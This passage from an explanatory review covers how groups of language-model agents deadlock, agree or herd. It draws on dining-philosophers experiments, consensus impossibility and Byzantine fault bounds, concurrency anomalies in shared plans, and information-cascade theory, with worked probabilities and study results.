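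Sequential play also looks slower. GPT-5.2's groups ate 0.12 meals per time step when acting in turn, compared with 0.45 when acting together. These figures may not be comparable, because Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe a sequential time step in one place as a full round of the table and in another as a single philosopher's turn. If it is a single turn, a sequential step includes only a fifth as many actions as a simultaneous one.

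Further experiments kept the simultaneous schedule but changed other conditions, mostly with Gemini alone. Letting all the philosophers send one round of messages before each action barely reduced the deadlock rate, from 90.0% to 86.7%. Three rounds brought the rate to 0 in 20 episodes, and five rounds brought it to 5%. Messages within a round are simultaneous, so after one round each philosopher knows what the others were planning but can't tell them how it will respond. Three rounds give the philosophers time to adopt different plans and learn of each other's changes, but required four to five times as many model calls. Showing the agents what had happened over the last three or five time steps, without letting them talk, had no detectable effect.

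A rule in the instructions worked just as well and required nothing extra. The researchers told even-numbered philosophers to pick up their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. If everyone obeys, deadlock is impossible, because it requires all five to be holding their left fork or all five their right, and the rule has some start on each side. Gemini's groups had no deadlocks in 20 episodes and ate more than under any other condition with five philosophers. Telling the philosophers to wait occasionally before grabbing a fork also eliminated deadlocks, but they ate less than half as much.

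With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a larger table has many more possible arrangements, and only one of them is a deadlock. This explanation fits agents that choose at random better than it fits identical models, because ten philosophers who all grab the left fork at once deadlock just as five do. The drop therefore remains largely unexplained.

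They conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's ability, determines whether a group deadlocks. The evidence is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the table also shows that the same change of schedule got three models out of deadlock and made no difference to a fourth, and all five models are now about a year old.

### Telling identical agents apart

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) named the underlying problem the *symmetry trap*. In its test, two copies of one model must clear eight targets within ten steps, acting simultaneously and without messages. A *competitive* target is cleared only if one agent picks it alone, so the agents must choose different targets. Clearing a *cooperative* target requires both agents to pick it in the same step. Agents that simply reasoned about the scene and took the most useful action succeeded in 96.7% of cooperative episodes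 and 40.7% of competitive ones.

The competitive failures follow a repeating pattern much like that of the ring of four. Both agents go for the most obvious target and collide, then revise their choice in the same way and collide again. When the targets were coloured balls on a table and the model's sampling randomness was switched off, such agents completed no competitive episodes. Labelling the agents "Leader" and "Follower" didn't help, because the labels don't indicate which targets belong to which agent.

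Randomness helps only somewhat. If two agents draw from the same probabilities over $K$ targets, they collide with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is smallest when all targets are equally likely and then equals $1/K$. With eight targets they avoid each other at most $7/8$ of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps they must do this with eight, six, four and two targets left, which has a probability of at most

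$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised competitive success to 72.7% but lowered cooperative success to 86.7%. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly relies on what it would choose. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time on cooperative targets, where the agents hardly needed them, and only about 30% of the time on competitive ones.

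In Yuan and colleagues' remedy, each agent works out from the scene how to divide the whole job, then takes the part that fits its public role. With this reasoning held fixed and randomness off, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of competitive episodes. Numbering the agents raised success to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. A difference that everyone can see and a common rule for acting on it are each nearly useless alone, so the group needs both, as in the odd-and-even rule for the philosophers.

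The order in which the prompt lists the targets can accidentally create a difference between the agents. When one agent saw the list in reverse, scores for agents that simply reasoned about the scene rose from 40.7% to 94.7% on competitive targets and fell from 96.7% to 0% on cooperative ones, because each agent was picking from the top of its own list. The experiment didn't test taking turns, which would let the second agent see the first one's choice before choosing.

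Agents can sometimes escape a loop on their own if they remember what has happened. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed models in rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents. All the agents chose between two colours at the same time, and each had to differ from its neighbours. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the aim was to reach a single clash and stay there. Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and could leave itself notes for the next round.

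OpenAI's o3 scored between 58 and 73 and the small GPT-4.1 Nano between 1 and 4, on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the start and 100 means the best possible state throughout. The o3 agents began by switching to whatever colour their neighbours weren't using, noticed that they were all switching together, and wrote themselves notes to wait a turn before switching. Waiting helps only if some agents wait while others move, which random sampling made possible here. In a smaller trial on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 found the more reliable method of using the agents' ID numbers to decide which should switch.

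A very simple program scored 75 to 83 on the three rings, higher than o3 on each. Each of its agents updates with probability 0.3 in each round. This is the same random waking that let the copying pair agree, and it needs no reasoning or memory. The o3 agents were better at staying in the best state once they reached it. With five runs per setting, only the large gaps are informative.

### Agreeing on a colour

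Language models are often better at agreeing on one choice than at making different choices. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents on five classic problems from distributed computing. The agents exchanged messages in a fixed number of synchronous rounds, then each gave its answer. When all the agents had to agree on a value, 0 or 1, five of the ten models succeeded at least 99% of the time. When neighbours had to choose different groups from a limited set, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 99% on the agreement task. Electing a single leader also requires agents to differ, yet several models did it almost perfectly. Every agent had a unique name, which a group can use to choose a leader.

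An agent that asks a question in one round gets an answer in the next round at the earliest, which Grötschla and colleagues list as a drawback of their schedule. They found that some groups settled on a sensible strategy too late to carry it out. In networks of 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never succeeded on any of the problems, including plain agreement.

Agreement is also harder when the agents want different things. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (October 2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue for up to 50 synchronous rounds. If all 36 agreed, each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour and £0.15 if not. Otherwise, nobody earned anything. In most games, half the agents preferred each colour. Six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180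 (72%).

The two totals cover different conditions. The open models had 116 of their successes in games where every message went to the whole network, which ChatGPT never played. In the six conditions that both faced, the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games, so the gap there is larger than in the totals. The open models are also about two years older. ChatGPT's agents were less stubborn, meaning they less often chose a colour that most of their neighbours rejected. They also passed on what they knew about more distant parts of the network.

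Without messages, ChatGPT agents failed to agree in any of 30 games on a network of nine tight groups of four, each joined to the next by a single link. Majority voting explains the failure. Once a group is all red, even a member with a blue neighbour outside it has mostly red neighbours, so nobody in the group has a reason to change. The groups would stay stuck even if the agents took turns. When neighbours could exchange messages, the agents agreed in 18 of 30 games.

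Jones and colleagues compare the open models unfavourably with people, who agreed in 18% to 95% of similar games, depending on the conditions. But in some of those experiments people could change colour at any moment and see others do so, while the models always moved simultaneously, in rounds. The researchers chose rounds partly because of limited computing power, and noted that some human experiments had used them too. Some of the apparent difference between the models and people in the real-time games could therefore come from the schedule.

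Simultaneous updating probably doesn't account for most of the gap. When Mistral Large, one of the more successful open models, failed to agree, the typical game ended with stable blocks of red and blue and a few agents wavering at the edges, rather than the whole group flipping back and forth. Sequential updating stops the flipping but leaves stable blocks of majority followers in place. Jones and colleagues could check this by running the same models on the same networks with one agent choosing at a time.

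## What can agents guarantee when messages arrive late?

Synchronous rounds need a barrier, a point where every agent waits for the others, so each round takes as long as its slowest agent. If one agent has crashed, the others wait forever. If they stop waiting after a minute, they may leave out an agent that was only slow and has already acted on a different answer. The waiting agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one, because in both cases no message has arrived.

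Researchers in distributed computing study what a group can still promise in this position. In their *consensus problem*, each agent starts with a value, such as 0 or 1, and may at some point *decide* on a value, which it can never change afterwards. A protocol must satisfy three conditions:

- *Agreement*: no two working agents decide differently.
- *Validity*: if all agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.
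- *Termination*: every working agent eventually decides.

Any two of these are easy to satisfy without the third. Agents that never decide can't disagree, for example, and agents that always decide 0 agree and finish but ignore what they started with.

Agreement and validity are *safety* properties, which means that a group violates them at a definite moment and can't repair the violation later. Termination is a *liveness* property. Nobody can point to a moment at which it failed, because the agents might still decide later. A protocol can guarantee safety however late messages arrive, but it can't always guarantee liveness.

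### A group that never decides

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three conditions if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one agent might crash. This holds even if no agent lies and the network delivers every message exactly once, though perhaps out of order. The proof assumes that agents have no shared clock and no way to detect a crash.

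A small example shows what can go wrong. Three agents start with the answers A, A and B. Any one of them might crash, so none can safely wait for more than two messages, counting its own. In each round, every agent sends its answer to everyone and waits for two answers. If the two match, the agent sends everyone an endorsement of that answer. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for two of these second messages. If both are endorsements, it decides on the endorsed answer. If only one is an endorsement, it adopts the endorsed answer for the next round. If both are blank, it keeps its current answer.

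This rule is safe because only an answer that two of the three agents hold can get an endorsement, and if one agent has seen two endorsements, every other agent sees at least one of them. But suppose that in every round, the first two answers to reach each agent are one A and one B. Then no agent endorses anything, each agent keeps its answer, and the next round starts from the same position. The group never decides, even though every message eventually arrives and no agent crashes. Telling agents that see two blanks to switch to A doesn't help, because a different pattern of deliveries can then keep the group at A, B, B forever.

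Fischer and colleagues showed that every deterministic protocol has a schedule like this. They treat the network as a scheduler that chooses which message to deliver next. The group's position is every agent's state plus all messages in transit. A position is *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible, and *univalent* if only one is.

The proof first shows that some starting position is bivalent. With three agents, each position in the sequence 000, 001, 011, 111 differs from the next in one agent's value. The first must lead to 0 and the last to 1, so if none were bivalent, two neighbouring positions would lead to different decisions. If the agent whose value differs between those two stays silent, the others can't tell which position they are in, and they must decide without it because it might have crashed. They therefore reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

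Next, the proof shows that the scheduler can always deliver any given message $m$, possibly after some others, and leave the group in a bivalent position. Suppose it can't. Then delivering $m$ always settles the outcome, on 0 in some positions and on 1 in others. So there must be two positions one step apart where delivering $m$ settles the outcome on 0 in the first and on 1 in the second. Let $m'$ be the message whose delivery leads from the first position to the second.

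If $m$ and $m'$ go to different agents, delivering $m$ and then $m'$ leads to the same position as delivering $m'$ and then $m$. But the first order guarantees a decision of 0 and the second a decision of 1, which is a contradiction. If both messages go to the same agent, suppose that agent pauses before it receives either. The others must again decide without it. When it resumes, the scheduler can still deliver $m$, which leads to 0, or $m'$ and then $m$, which leads to 1. One of these outcomes contradicts the decision the others have already made.

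The scheduler can now deliver each agent's oldest message in turn, first running whatever other steps are needed to keep the position bivalent. Every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but no agent ever decides. This happens even though no agent crashes, because the agents can't wait for everyone when one of them might have crashed.

A run can continue forever only if messages are delivered in exactly the right way at every step. Random delays are unlikely to produce that for long, but someone who controls delivery could do it on purpose. Fischer and colleagues wrote that consensus may still be solvable in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring termination only with probability 1.

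### Coins and time limits

*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) took the second route. With three agents, its protocol is the rule above, except that an agent that sees no endorsement flips a coin to choose its next answer. Whatever the scheduler does, each round has at least a 1/8 chance that every coin lands on the answer the majority held. All three agents then hold the same answer and decide in the next round. The chance that they are still split is at most $(7/8)^{10} \approx 26\%$ after ten rounds and about 0.1% after fifty.

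The protocol works as long as fewer than half the agents crash, even if the scheduler knows everything that has happened so far. With $n$ agents, however, the same argument guarantees only a $2^{-n}$ chance per round, and Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may be exponential. The expected number stays constant if the number of possible crashes grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

The other route keeps the agents deterministic and assumes that delays aren't unlimited forever. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied two versions of this assumption. In one, delivery time has a limit that the agents don't know. In the other, they know the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment, the *global stabilisation time*. Their protocols preserve agreement and validity however late messages are, and finish once the limit holds.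 To survive $f$ crashes they need at least $2f+1$ agents. With only $2f$, a long delay could split the group into halves, each of which would have to assume that the other had crashed and decide alone.

When an agent misses a time limit, it is safer to suspect that it has crashed than to assume so. Dwork and colleagues reject treating every late agent as crashed because, if the limit is too short, the group may soon count all its members as faulty, and the guarantees cover only agents that aren't. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, showed that agents can reach consensus using components that guess which agents have crashed, even if these components make infinitely many mistakes.

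### Agents that lie

A Byzantine agent can tell one agent A and another B. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that agents exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. A group of $n$ agents can therefore tolerate $f$ Byzantine agents only if

$$n \ge 3f+1.$$

When messages may be late, agreement among $n$ agents, up to $f$ of them Byzantine, requires $n \ge 3f+1$. An agent can't wait for more than $n-f$ agents, since the other $f$ may never answer. Any two sets of $n-f$ agents share at least $n-2f$ members. If all the shared members were Byzantine, they could support A to one honest agent and B to another, and the two would decide differently. To guarantee that the overlap includes an honest agent, $n-2f$ must be at least $f+1$, which gives the bound. For example, with three agents and one liar,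 two pairs may share only the liar, but with four agents, any two sets of three share at least two agents, one of whom must be honest.

If the members of a synchronous group sign their messages, they can reach agreement with any number of Byzantine members. Dwork and colleagues show that if delays are bounded only eventually, the group needs at least $3f+1$ agents to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, even with signatures. Honest agents can expose a liar by comparing two contradictory signed messages, but they may do so too late.

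### Which work needs an agreed order?

Agents that process the same messages in the same order, by the same deterministic rule, all reach the same result, but agreeing on that order is as hard as consensus. If agents can agree on an order, they can reach consensus by each sending a value and deciding on the first value in that order. They can also use a consensus protocol to build an order, by choosing the first message, then each one after it. Chandra and Toueg proved that each problem reduces to the other in asynchronous groups whose members may crash.

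Groups of language models usually get their order from one central program that adds each reply to a list. This avoids the problem while the program is running, but if it crashes, the group stops too. (A log of which messages each agent had read before it wrote requires less, because agents don't have to agree on one order for everything.)

Some tasks need no agreed message order. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two tasks on a network of machines: detecting deadlocks and deleting data that nothing refers to any more. To detect deadlocks, machines share facts about which process is waiting for which, and any closed loop of waiting processes is a deadlock. A machine that finds a loop can report it at once, because further facts can only reveal more loops. But a machine that has found no reference to an item can't safely delete it, because a reference might be in a message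 that hasn't arrived yet.

The first task is *monotonic*, meaning that more input never takes away output. If $P(S)$ is what a program produces from inputs $S$, then

$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T).$$

By the CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity), a program can run consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means exchanging messages to confirm that nothing else is coming, as agents do at a barrier.

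Agents can add notes to a shared record in any order and end up with the same set of notes, but retracting or overwriting notes in different orders can give different results. Hellerstein and Alvaro use an online shopping cart as an example. If "add the book" and "remove the book" reach two servers in opposite orders, the servers may end up with different carts. If each server instead keeps one growing list of additions and another of removals, both servers end up with the same two lists. Checkout still depends on order, because any update that arrives afterwards is lost. To prevent this, the customer's browser can send a list of all earlier updates with the checkout request, so that each server can wait for any it hasn't received.

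*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome and illustrates the approach with an election. Three voters each cast one ballot that they can't change. As soon as two ballots name the same candidate, anyone who has seen them can announce the winner, because the third can't alter the result. It is also safe to announce "no majority so far", but announcing "no majority" as the final result is safe only if someone closes the polls, a decision the whole group must respect.

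Debating language models, unlike these voters, can change their answers, so even a majority of them isn't safe to announce as final.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) applies the CALM theorem to language models that plan a trip using a shared notebook. The agents only add entries, so Meiklejohn argues that they need no locks or other coordination. The theorem explains why every agent eventually has the same notes, but their conclusions can still depend on timing, because a model that has read three entries may write something different from one that has read five.

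### Two agents, one plan

Overwriting causes problems even when no message is lost and no agent crashes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) describes an invented case in which one agent books a flight while another changes the trip date for the user.

| Step | Date in shared plan | Booking agent | Agent acting for the user |
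|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 June | Reads "14 June" and starts drafting | |
| 2 | 21 June | Still drafting | Changes the date to 21 June |
| 3 | 21 June | Books a flight for 14 June | |

A *stale read* happens when an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first then acts on the old one. Databases have the same problem, but a language model may spend seconds or minutes between reading and writing, which leaves more time for the value to change. The agent's action may also be impossible to undo, as with a payment or an email.

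Khan tested three small workflows with GPT-4o, running each 100 times without protection. When an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it, every run had a stale read, as the design guaranteed. When a planner finished before an executor started, no run had one. In a chain of three agents handling a support ticket, 33% of runs had a stale read, and the order in which the models called their tools determined which ones. Khan designed the workflows to cover this range, so the rates don't show how common stale reads are in deployed systems. Khan also reproduced a related bug in real software, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, where one update silently overwrites another.

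Locking an entry before reading it eliminated stale reads in all three workflows. In the support-ticket chain, it raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If agents need more than one entry, locks can lead to the same deadlock as the philosophers' forks. The alternative is to let agents work without locks and reject a write if anything the writing agent read has since changed. This left stale reads in 3% of the support-ticket runs, because the version Khan used didn't check agents that read without writing. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, each rejected write required about one extra model response, so this method adds little work when conflicts are rare.

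### Groups of models that fail to settle

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each language model in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number from 0 to 50. The group had to agree on one of those starting numbers, and no agent had a reason to prefer one over another. In each synchronous round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

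Berdoz and colleagues found that only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. In most failures, the group ran out of rounds before agreeing. Agreement on an invalid result remained rare even with Byzantine agents, so the groups mainly lost liveness rather than safety.

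The impossibility result doesn't explain these stalls, because no message was late and no agent crashed. A program in which every agent adopts the lowest number proposed would have succeeded every time after one exchange. Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present. Both models are small, and several models in the AGENTSNET tests almost always agreed, so the study doesn't show that language models in general can't agree.

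Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a method from distributed computing would help agents agree. Fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B had to agree on a number from 0 to 50 while up to nine Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement. The $3f+1$ bound allows up to seven Byzantine agents alongside fifteen honest ones. But in ten trials at the standard setting, the honest agents agreed only once with two Byzantine agents and three times with four.

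The researchers then added a filter, a program that sorts the proposals and removes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest before an agent sees them. With $f=1$, for example, it reduces 3, 20, 21, 22 and 48 to 20, 21 and 22. With the filter, all ten trials succeeded in both cases. This is consistent with the theory, which establishes that some protocol can succeed but doesn't guarantee that every set of instructions will.

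It is less clear how much protection the filter gives. The Byzantine agents always pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could evade it. The agents also broadcast their proposals, so the test left out the contradictory private messages that make Byzantine agents dangerous. Part of the benefit also seems unrelated to attackers. With no Byzantine agents, removing the six lowest and six highest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten trials, probably because each model then had only a few similar numbers to choose from.

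### When to stop waiting

Waiting for every language model to answer can take a long time. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports times for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in rounds with a barrier, where each round ends only when all the models have finished. On simple maths problems, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 15.2. On competition problems from the AIME, the times were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. Removing one model wouldn't solve this, because the slowest model changes between rounds. On the simple problems, DeepSeek-R1 finished last in 50% of rounds and GPT-5 mini in 42%.

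Stopping at the first majority is risky too, because that majority may be wrong. In one example, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority now has the right answer, 13.

The Aegean system has a leader that collects answers and continues once enough agents have replied. It stops when at least $\alpha$ agents give the same answer for $\beta$ rounds in a row. With three agents and $\alpha=2$, accuracy on simple maths problems was 85% for $\beta=1$ and about 98% for $\beta=2$, and further rounds only added time. Compared with a system that used barriers and a limit on rounds, Aegean cut the average time on these problems from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds with commercial models. Across four benchmarks, its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that system's. Aegean saved time both by running fewer rounds and by not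 waiting for slow agents within each round. Continuing without slow agents also gives fast ones more influence, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's answers never get worse, assuming that an agent's new answer is always at least as good as the best one it has read. Their data don't fully support this assumption. After reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the AIME problems, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3% to 54.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone had scored 70%. They also prove termination for a leader that may answer after two rounds, but they don't prove that $\alpha$ agents will ever agree for $\beta$ rounds, so a system that waits for such agreement still needs a limit on rounds.

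### Which guarantees carry over to language models?

The impossibility result applies to deterministic agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that samples its words at random. But random sampling doesn't provide Ben-Or's guarantee, which depends on coins that can land either way in every round. A model that gives one answer a very high probability may repeat it almost every time. If this might keep a group from agreeing, the designer can have the surrounding program flip the coin.

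The $3f+1$ bound and the need for a surviving majority come from what agents can learn from their messages, so both apply however capable the model is.

The positive guarantees hold only for agents that follow the protocol exactly, and both studies of number games show that a prompted model may not. Ordinary code can run the protocol instead, while the models supply answers and reasons. The code counts votes, handles late messages and records a decision that no model can later change. That decision can satisfy agreement, and also termination under the right timing assumptions, even if the models keep changing their answers.

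The decision can still be wrong, and because it is irrevocable, the group can't correct it later. If the code had recorded the first majority in Ruan and colleagues' example, the group would have been left with 17.

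## Why can deciding one after another lock in a mistake?

A group can settle permanently on a wrong answer even if every message arrives on time and every agent reasons perfectly. Suppose agents in a line choose A or B one at a time and can't change their choices. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three, independently of the others. Each also sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. If the line is long, the combined signals almost certainly identify the right answer. Yet the chance that nearly everyone chooses wrongly is 20% to 29%, depending on how agents break ties.

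Banerjee discovered this problem in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch discovered it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

### How the third agent comes to ignore its own evidence

Bayes' rule says how an agent should combine pieces of evidence. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{evidence})}{P(B \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid A)}{P(\text{evidence} \mid B)}.$$

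Suppose A and B are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A signal for A has probability 2/3 if A is right and 1/3 if B is right, so it doubles the odds on A, while a signal for B halves them.

Agent 1 has only its own signal and follows it, so its choice reveals the signal to everyone. Suppose it chooses A. If agent 2 also has a signal for A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A, and it chooses A. If agent 2 has a signal for B, the two signals cancel out, leaving A and B equally likely. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, the agent then tosses a coin.

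Agent 3 now sees two choices of A but has a signal for B. It knows that agent 1 had a signal for A, which makes the odds 2 to 1. Agent 2's choice is weaker evidence, because it might have come from a coin toss. If A is right, agent 2 chooses A with probability $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac56$. If B is right, it does so with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. Its choice therefore multiplies the odds by 5/4. Agent 3's own signal halves them, which gives

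$$2 \times \tfrac54 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac54.$$

A is still the better bet, with a probability of 5/9, so agent 3 chooses A. It would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so its choice reveals nothing about its signal. Agent 4 is then in the same position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after it, a pattern called an information cascade.

If agent 2 chooses differently from agent 1, it must have had the opposite signal. The two signals cancel out, so agent 3 decides as if it were first. In general, a cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two choices.

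To find how often the group gets stuck on the wrong answer, suppose A is right and look at the first two choices. Both are right with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac56 = \tfrac59$, and both are wrong with probability $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac29$. Otherwise they differ and the process starts again. The chance that a long line ends in a wrong cascade is therefore

$$\frac{2/9}{5/9 + 2/9} = \frac27 \approx 29\%.$$

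If torn agents follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the first two choices are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 1/5. A torn agent is no worse off doing this, since both answers look equally good to it, and its choice gives later agents better information.

In Banerjee's formal model, agents choose from a whole line of options, only one of which pays off, and some agents have no signal. If half the agents have a signal and half of those signals are right, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however many agents there are.

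### Comparison with an independent vote

If nine agents vote at the same time, each following its own signal, the majority is right about 86% of the time. The same nine agents do worse if they vote one after another, and the gap grows as the group gets larger.

| Agents | Majority right, voting simultaneously | Majority right, in turn, torn agents follow own signal | Majority right, in turn, torn agents toss a coin |
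|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| 9 | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| 51 | 99% | 80% | 71% |

Three agents who take turns reach the same majority decision as they would in a simultaneous vote, provided that agents with evenly balanced evidence follow their own signals, because two matching choices are already a majority. In larger groups, every member adds a new signal to a simultaneous vote, but later choices in a sequence add no information once a cascade starts. If agents with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin instead, the odds that A is correct are 5 to 2 after two choices of A and remain 5 to 2 after two thousand.

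The outcome therefore depends on who goes first. If the first two of nine agents have signals for A and the other seven have signals for B, all nine choose A. Banerjee describes a starker case with 100 diners and two restaurants, where restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine diners have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels out the first's, so the second diner relies on A's slight initial advantage and also chooses A. Everyone else then does the same. If the others had known that the second diner would follow their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

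When signals are weak, watching others barely helps. If each signal is right 51% of the time, a long sequence ends in the right cascade only about 51.3% of the time, whereas a simultaneous vote still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Putting the best-informed agent first can make things worse. If agent 1's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, all the later agents copy agent 1's choice. In the coin-toss version, that lowers the group's accuracy from 71% to just over 67%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that having the least accurate agents decide first may be better. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, as an old precedent. According to the Talmud, its judges voted in inverse order of seniority.

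### What breaks a cascade

A cascade starts when the evidence in earlier choices outweighs any signal the next agent could have. This never happens if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Some agent eventually has enough evidence to go against the crowd, and later agents can infer that its evidence was strong. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a group eventually settles on the right answer under this condition, but can get stuck on the wrong one if signal strength has a limit.

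That guarantee may take a very long time to matter. If very strong signals are rare enough, the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* also notes that no data could show whether such signals are extremely rare or nonexistent. For a group of a few dozen agents, the important question is how soon someone is likely to have strong evidence.

Showing reasons as well as choices can prevent a cascade. If every agent can see all the earlier signals, evidence keeps accumulating and agents late in a long line choose correctly. But in a version the review describes, where each agent also sees only its immediate predecessor's signal, wrong cascades can still form and last forever. People who explain their choices often pass on only some of the reasons they have heard, so a discussion may fall well short of full disclosure.

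Agents can also reveal their evidence by stating how confident they are. Suppose each agent gives its probability that A is right, and the first two say 67% and 80%. If the third says 67%, everyone can tell that its signal was for B, even though the agent still favours A. A cascade can't form, because every signal changes the stated probability.

Adding only a few more options can leave agents learning less from each other. In the review's example, the truth is either 0 or 1, and each agent gets a signal that is right 70% of the time. Agents choose a number from 0 to 1, and their penalty is its squared distance from the truth. If they can choose only 0 or 1, agent 1 follows its signal, for an expected penalty of 0.3. If they can also choose 1/2, agent 1 does so whatever its signal, because the penalty is then only 0.25. Its choice reveals nothing about its signal, so later agents face the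 same decision and also choose 1/2.

A new public fact can break a cascade. Suppose the odds on A are 5 to 2 after many identical choices, and everyone then learns of one new signal for B. The odds fall to 5 to 4. The next agent will now choose B if their own signal is for B, so agents start using their signals again. However many agents have joined the cascade, the new fact needs to outweigh only the few choices that started it.

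Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public signals help when signals are right 75% of the time. The thousandth agent is in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand agents, and 98% with an average of ten.

A public fact that comes before the first choice can do harm if it is only slightly more accurate than a private signal, because all the agents then follow it and reveal none of their own evidence. After a cascade has started, the same fact can only help, because the agents' choices have already stopped revealing their evidence.

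### Letting some agents decide alone first

A designer can combine the independence of a simultaneous vote with the benefits of learning from others. Banerjee proposed hiding all earlier choices from the first few agents, then revealing them to everyone who comes later. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls these early agents "guinea pigs" and examines whether forcing them to decide early is worthwhile, both for society and for a firm selling a product. The paper suggests that firms' promotions may be attempts to overcome herding.

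Suppose nine agents decide alone, each with a signal that is right two times in three. The rest then choose in turn, following their own signals when torn. If the nine split 5 to 4, the next agent may still use its own signal, but any wider split starts a cascade at once. Agents late in the line are right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if everyone chooses in turn from the start.

Under the mixed schedule, the first nine agents are each right 67% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the first nine in an ordinary sequence, because they can't learn from each other. Only later agents benefit. In groups of 18 or more, the mixed schedule produces more right answers overall. Agents who don't yet know their position might all agree to the mixed schedule, but once they know, those in the first group would rather be in the second.

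Independent agents can be scattered through the sequence instead of all coming first. In a 2016 model by Bohren, described in the review, some agents decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Their choices can break a wrong cascade, but nobody knows which choices were independent. The agents who do see earlier choices end up right if they know roughly how many others also saw them. If they greatly underestimate that number, they mistake followers' choices for independent evidence and can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, their opinions keep fluctuating. A record of what each agent had read before choosing would remove the need to guess who had seen earlier choices.

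### When agents choose their own moment

So far, the agents have acted in an order set by someone else. If they decide for themselves when to act, each has a reason to let others go first. Suppose eight of nine agents follow their own signals immediately. The ninth is right 67% of the time if it does the same, but 86% of the time if it waits and combines its signal with the eight choices. But if all nine wait, none learns anything from the others.

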